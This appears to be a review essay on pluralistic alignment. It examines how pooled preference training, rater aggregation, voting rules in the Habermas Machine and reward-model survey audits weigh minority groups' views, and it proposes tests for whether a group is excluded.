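In an experiment with two groups, the distance between them is the same for both, so neither can be more discordant. The tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2 can therefore vary a group's share but can't show what happens to a group when several others agree with each other and disagree with it. Wang and colleagues claim that even the largest group can lose its weight this way, but that requires at least three groups, with the largest disagreeing with the others. Gopinadh and colleagues had three groups but made them equal, and Srewa and colleagues had many but weighted them equally.

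Simulated preferences also make the remedies look easier than they probably are. Every user in a Tulu2 group follows the same prompt, so sorting users by their choices works almost perfectly. Real groups overlap and disagree internally, so sorting might put a small group's members with the majority before max-min training could protect them. GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results, so a model could score well by matching GPT-4's idea of what each group likes.

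Weighting by group size helps only if a group is behind because it is small. Robust and adaptive weights respond to poor results whatever their cause, but they need an accurate estimate of how each group is doing, which is often unavailable for small groups. Sharing traits across groups improves the estimate when their tastes overlap. None of these methods lets a single answer satisfy two groups that want opposite things. Max-min can only produce a compromise between them, and if no response suits both, each group may get the answer it wants half the time.

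To test exclusion directly, researchers could train one model on the preferences of three groups, varying the largest group's share of the training data separately from how much its preferences differ from those of the other two. They could also repeat the training without the largest group and compare the two models' answers.

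## Evidence from real raters, surveys and released models

In simulations, researchers choose each group's preferences. One way to measure how differently real groups' preferences shape a model is to train a separate model on each group's ratings, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026).

### Models trained on one group's ratings

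The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online panel. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some offensive ones.

Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale. In that case, if half the women rated an answer above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of the men would.

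Members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven starting models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women and men. On this subject, the groups' ratings mostly moved the models' scores in the same direction, unlike those of the opposed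 groups in many of the theorems and simulations.

GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The groups themselves didn't rate the finished models, so the lower score for models trained on Black participants' ratings doesn't show that those models serve Black users worse. These participants already found the original answers more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the answers less. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more like White participants do.

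### Majority votes and dissenting raters

About three people rated each answer, and they gave differing ratings 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of dealing with this before training:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

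Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The paper concludes that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement among raters may be an essential safety signal.

Majority voting may do worse mainly because it discards the strength of people's judgements. Averaging also turns several ratings into one number, but it did about as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2, so a strong dissenter still affects the average. The team also found that ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than ratings converted to two categories, which supports the same explanation.

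The poor result for full agreement may just reflect a lack of data. If raters differ on 85% of the answers, only about 260 of the 1,761 remain.

These results suggest that keeping dissent makes a model less toxic. They don't show that doing so protects any particular group, because the study measured average toxicity and the dissenters could be different people for each answer. The paper also reports that its sample has too few conservatives, older people and members of gender minorities.

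### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

A majority vote also assumes that each prompt has one best answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Hidden Consensus* with an example from Malaysia. A person asked when the country became independent might reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

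In the study, twenty Malaysians rated answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged whether each of a prompt's three answers was acceptable, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. On each of these prompts, a method that keeps one winner would discard an answer with majority support.

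Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, which is enough to explain the 79% without any difference in culture or outlook. If each judgement were independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, an answer would get at least two votes out of three 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. On the paper's stricter test, which counts only answers that all three raters accepted, 21.5% of prompts had two or more, compared with the 18% expected from independent judgements.

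It is also unclear whether anyone was excluded. The paper describes four prompts on which majority voting would discard a widely accepted answer, but all three raters also accepted the winning answer on each of these prompts. Evidence of exclusion would be a set of prompts on which the people who accept the losing answer reject the winning one and consistently belong to the same group. The researchers could not look for this pattern because they had too few raters and assigned them to prompts at random.

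Some winners were also arbitrary, because two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts. This may partly explain why the answer labelled A won on 57 prompts and B on only 36, although participants accepted B more often overall (220 times, against 212 for A).

Chua and colleagues present their work as diagnosing a measurement problem and do not claim to estimate opinion in Malaysia. They selected 44 people, of whom 20 remained after filtering, and some age groups had only one member. A language model wrote the prompts based on online discussions, and language models also wrote the answers.

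A survey the paper cites gives better evidence of a divided population. In 2024, the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A model that reproduced the national figures would understate Malay support for the privileges by 24 percentage points and East Malaysian support for equal treatment by 17.

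### Leaving out people's opinions

Retraining a model without a group's ratings takes a lot of compute. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) could test the effect of removing people's opinions without retraining, because their model read those opinions in its prompt.

A team at the AI company DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to write statements that small groups of people in the United Kingdom would endorse. Each person first wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then wrote 16 candidate statements based on those opinions, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The system chose the statement with the highest average prediction, and everyone rated their agreement with it and its quality on seven-point scales.

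For some statements, the researchers silently left the opinions of one or two members of a five-person group out of the model's input. All five people still rated the result. The excluded members agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on average (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same (a difference of 0.10, with an interval that included zero). This suggests that the model used the opinions it was given rather than writing pleasant statements that anyone would accept.

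This is direct evidence that individual opinions influenced the statements, and few studies have comparable evidence for real people. The effect is modest, less than half a point on a 1-to-7 scale, but the average might understate a dissenter's influence for two reasons. On about half the questions in the main evaluation, all members of a group were on the same side, so leaving one out should make little difference. And even in a divided group, someone with similar views to the person left out may still have contributed an opinion.

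The average also combines people in the majority and the minority. A separate figure for lone dissenters would show whether their opinions counted as much as everyone else's. The test concerns opinions in a prompt, so it can't show how much influence Chinchilla's raters had during training.

Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing the statement that maximized either the lowest predicted agreement in the group (the max-min objective) or the product of everyone's predicted agreement. Neither rule reliably changed the average agreement or the agreement of the most dissatisfied person. Each rule chose from only 16 statements, which the model had already written to suit the group, so there may have been little room for improvement.

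More encouragingly, the model often found a compromise. In 41% of cases where a question divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements. In the mortgage example and many of the theorems, every available response leaves one side with nothing, but a model that writes free text can sometimes write a response that both sides at least partly accept.

### The weight of minority opinions in the Habermas Machine

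The same line of work led to the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*). The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system chooses a statement by simulated election rather than by average predicted agreement. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

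To measure the minority's weight, the researchers used a program that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line in this space from "disagree" to "agree" and found where each opinion and each group statement fell on it. They then looked for the weight w that best fits

position of the statement ≈ w · (position of the minority) + (1 − w) · (position of the majority)

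On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. The minority's estimated weight, w, was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in those revised after criticism, somewhat more than its share. With the majority's position at 1 and the minority's at −1, these weights put the first statement at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28.

This weight is weaker evidence of influence than the leave-out test because it is based on where a statement falls on the line. If a model always wrote mild statements without using the minority's opinions, its statements would still fall between the two sides, and the minority would get a positive weight despite having had no influence. The line is also a rough measure of opinion, since a person's position on it accounts for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed.

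Another experiment in the study tested influence directly by comparing revised statements from a system that was given people's criticisms with statements from one that was not. The 245 participants ranked the first system's statements higher, so the criticisms improved the statements for the group as a whole.

Opinion shifted towards the majority even though the text gave each side proportional weight. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that seeing more majority-leaning statements caused the shift. The shift still makes it harder to assess how well a statement represents people, because the gap between the statement and their views can close when the text changes or when people change their minds.

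### Averages and guarantees

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the minority's influence in the Habermas Machine holds only on average. The mean weight would also be 0.29 if half the groups gave their minority a weight of 0.58 and the other half gave it none. The voting rule would not protect the minorities given no weight, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else.

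They propose giving each group of participants a veto in proportion to its size. Group T can block statement a if

share of possible statements that everyone in T prefers to a > 1 − (share of participants in T)

Under the proposed rule, a group with 30% of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of what the model might write. If a model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Habermas Machine's rule would select the insult. The proposed rule would let any group with more than 1% of the participants block it if all its members preferred the neutral statements.

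This rule protects groups from the statements they like least, but it doesn't guarantee them their favourite. If the model that writes the statements mostly produces text that suits the majority, a minority will rarely find enough alternatives that it likes better, so it will rarely be able to use its veto. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the participants. Their experiments used preferences simulated by ChatGPT, so we don't yet know how the rule would work with real groups.

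Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, treat the voting rule as adjustable and note that a different rule could amplify minority voices. They prefer rankings to measures of how strongly people feel, because participants could exaggerate their feelings to gain influence. Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects to the goal of consensus itself, arguing that designing a system to reach it may conflict with the free discussion that deliberation is meant to protect.

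On the public-input platforms Polis and Remesh, people submit statements and vote on one another's. According to Chooi and colleagues, both platforms rank statements by whether they have high approval in every cluster of users. This prevents a large cluster from outvoting a small one, provided the software has identified the small one as a cluster. But statements that divide the clusters rank low, so a developer who trained a model only on the top statements would get little guidance on the questions where groups differ most.

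The Habermas Machine's results may not carry over to large consultations either, since its groups had about five members. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on a larger scale by having them summarise opinions collected from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result. The models had received the minority's opinions, so a view can disappear from a model's output even when it was in the input.

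### Whose survey answers do models match?

Most people affected by a language model never rate its answers or write an opinion for it. Researchers can still compare a released model's answers with surveys of the groups those people belong to. OpinionQA, the 2023 collection of American survey questions that Wang and colleagues used for their equilibria, allows comparisons by demographic group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that GlobalOpinionQA reports opinion by country.

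*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used OpinionQA to audit seven openly available reward models, all from 2023. Auditing reward models avoids some of the difficulties with chat models, which may refuse a question or give an answer that doesn't fit the options. Each reward model scored every option for 493 questions. Elle converted the scores to probabilities with the exponential formula from the Bradley-Terry model, then measured how close those probabilities were to the answers of 60 groups.

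The best-matched groups included people with incomes under $30,000, people whose political party was "Other", and less educated people from the American South. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. The order of the groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was most consistent for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much less consistent for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05).

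How closely a reward model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Elle suggests that more capable models might match people better. The scale of the scores could also explain the difference. For example, if two reward models both score "yes" above "no", one by 0.1 points and the other by 3, the formula gives "yes" probabilities of 52% and 95%. A population that splits 60 to 40 in favour of "yes" is much closer to the first model, although both models give "yes" the higher score.

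The scale of a reward model's scores could account for some of the agreement about which groups fare worst. A reward model whose scores are all similar gives every option nearly the same probability, so it will seem to match any group whose members are evenly divided. With two options, an even split is 0.05 away from a group that divides 55 to 45, but 0.40 away from one that divides 90 to 10, even if the model has learned nothing about either group. Groups with firm political or religious views may tend to resemble the second group. To rule this out, an audit should report how well each group matches a model that gives all options equal probability.

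Elle argues that consistent rankings matter because reward models that rank answers identically would produce the same language model. This is true only if training picks the top answer. With a KL penalty, the resulting model also depends on the size of the score differences.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five language models to answer as members of different demographic groups. Their answers were closest to real opinion for Black personas and furthest for White ones. But two of the five models were further from people's actual opinions than random answers would have been, so their overall inaccuracy is a bigger problem than the difference between groups.

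Prompts that name a group may not have much effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's answers with Pew survey data and found that replacing the whole demographic identity in an ordinary prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error. These small changes didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the new group's real opinions. Descriptions of race had the weakest effect, and their effect depended most on the prompt's wording. Elle likewise found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models away from their biases.

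### Why a poor match does not identify the cause

Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, but a released model answers yes only 5% of the time. Pooled training could have caused this gap. Suppose also that 45% of the model's users would answer yes, but only 30% of the raters the developer recruited would. If the model started out giving both answers equally often, preference training with a KL penalty of 0.29 would lower its share of yes answers to about 5%. Of the 55-point gap, 15 points would come from the group's difference from other users, 15 from the choice of raters, and 25 from training magnifying the raters' majority.

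A model that already answered yes only 10% of the time before preference training would also end up answering yes about 5% of the time with the same raters and a penalty of 1, which does not magnify their preferences. Most of the gap would then come from the model's initial training text. An auditor who sees only the finished model can't tell which case produced it.

A subgroup's apparent exclusion may have explanations other than pooling, pretraining and recruitment. Raters can only choose among the answers a developer shows them, and those may be too alike to include one the group prefers. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Ali and colleagues, compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Developers also set rules, for example that a model should not take sides on abortion. A survey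 question that forces a choice then measures something the model would rarely do for a user. The order or wording of the options may also change the answer.

Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The same model before and after preference training |
| Choice of raters | Retraining with raters weighted to resemble the users |
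| Answers shown to raters | Whether any of those answers expressed the group's view |
| Developer's rules | Training with and without the rules |
| Wording of the audit | The same questions reworded, reordered or answered in free text |
| Pooling | Retraining without the group's ratings, and on its ratings alone |

A model is easy to compare before and after preference training when its developer releases both versions. Two earlier results suggest that this training can move a model away from some groups' views. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues as evidence that models often answer from an English-speaking cultural viewpoint even in other languages, and that this tendency can increase after training on human feedback. Chooi and colleagues cite work by Rozado from the same year, in which models seemed less politically moderate after this training.

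Neither result isolates the effect of pooling, because preference training introduces the raters, the developer's rules and the pooling together. The second result is also ambiguous, because a model that answers political questions almost at random will look moderate.

None of these audits recovers the influence weight of any group in a deployed model, and the model's answers alone are not enough to infer it. If one group answers yes 80% of the time and another 20%, a model that answers yes 65% of the time fits a mixture with a weight of 0.75 on the first group. But the model could also have learned to answer yes 65% of the time from its pretraining text, without ratings from either group. Tessler and colleagues applied the same calculation to group statements, but they knew that the opinions of both sides had gone into the prompt.

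The developer of a deployed model can check for subgroup exclusion more easily than an outside auditor can. If the developer recorded who made each comparison, it can calculate each group's share of the comparisons and run the removal test on a smaller version of the model.
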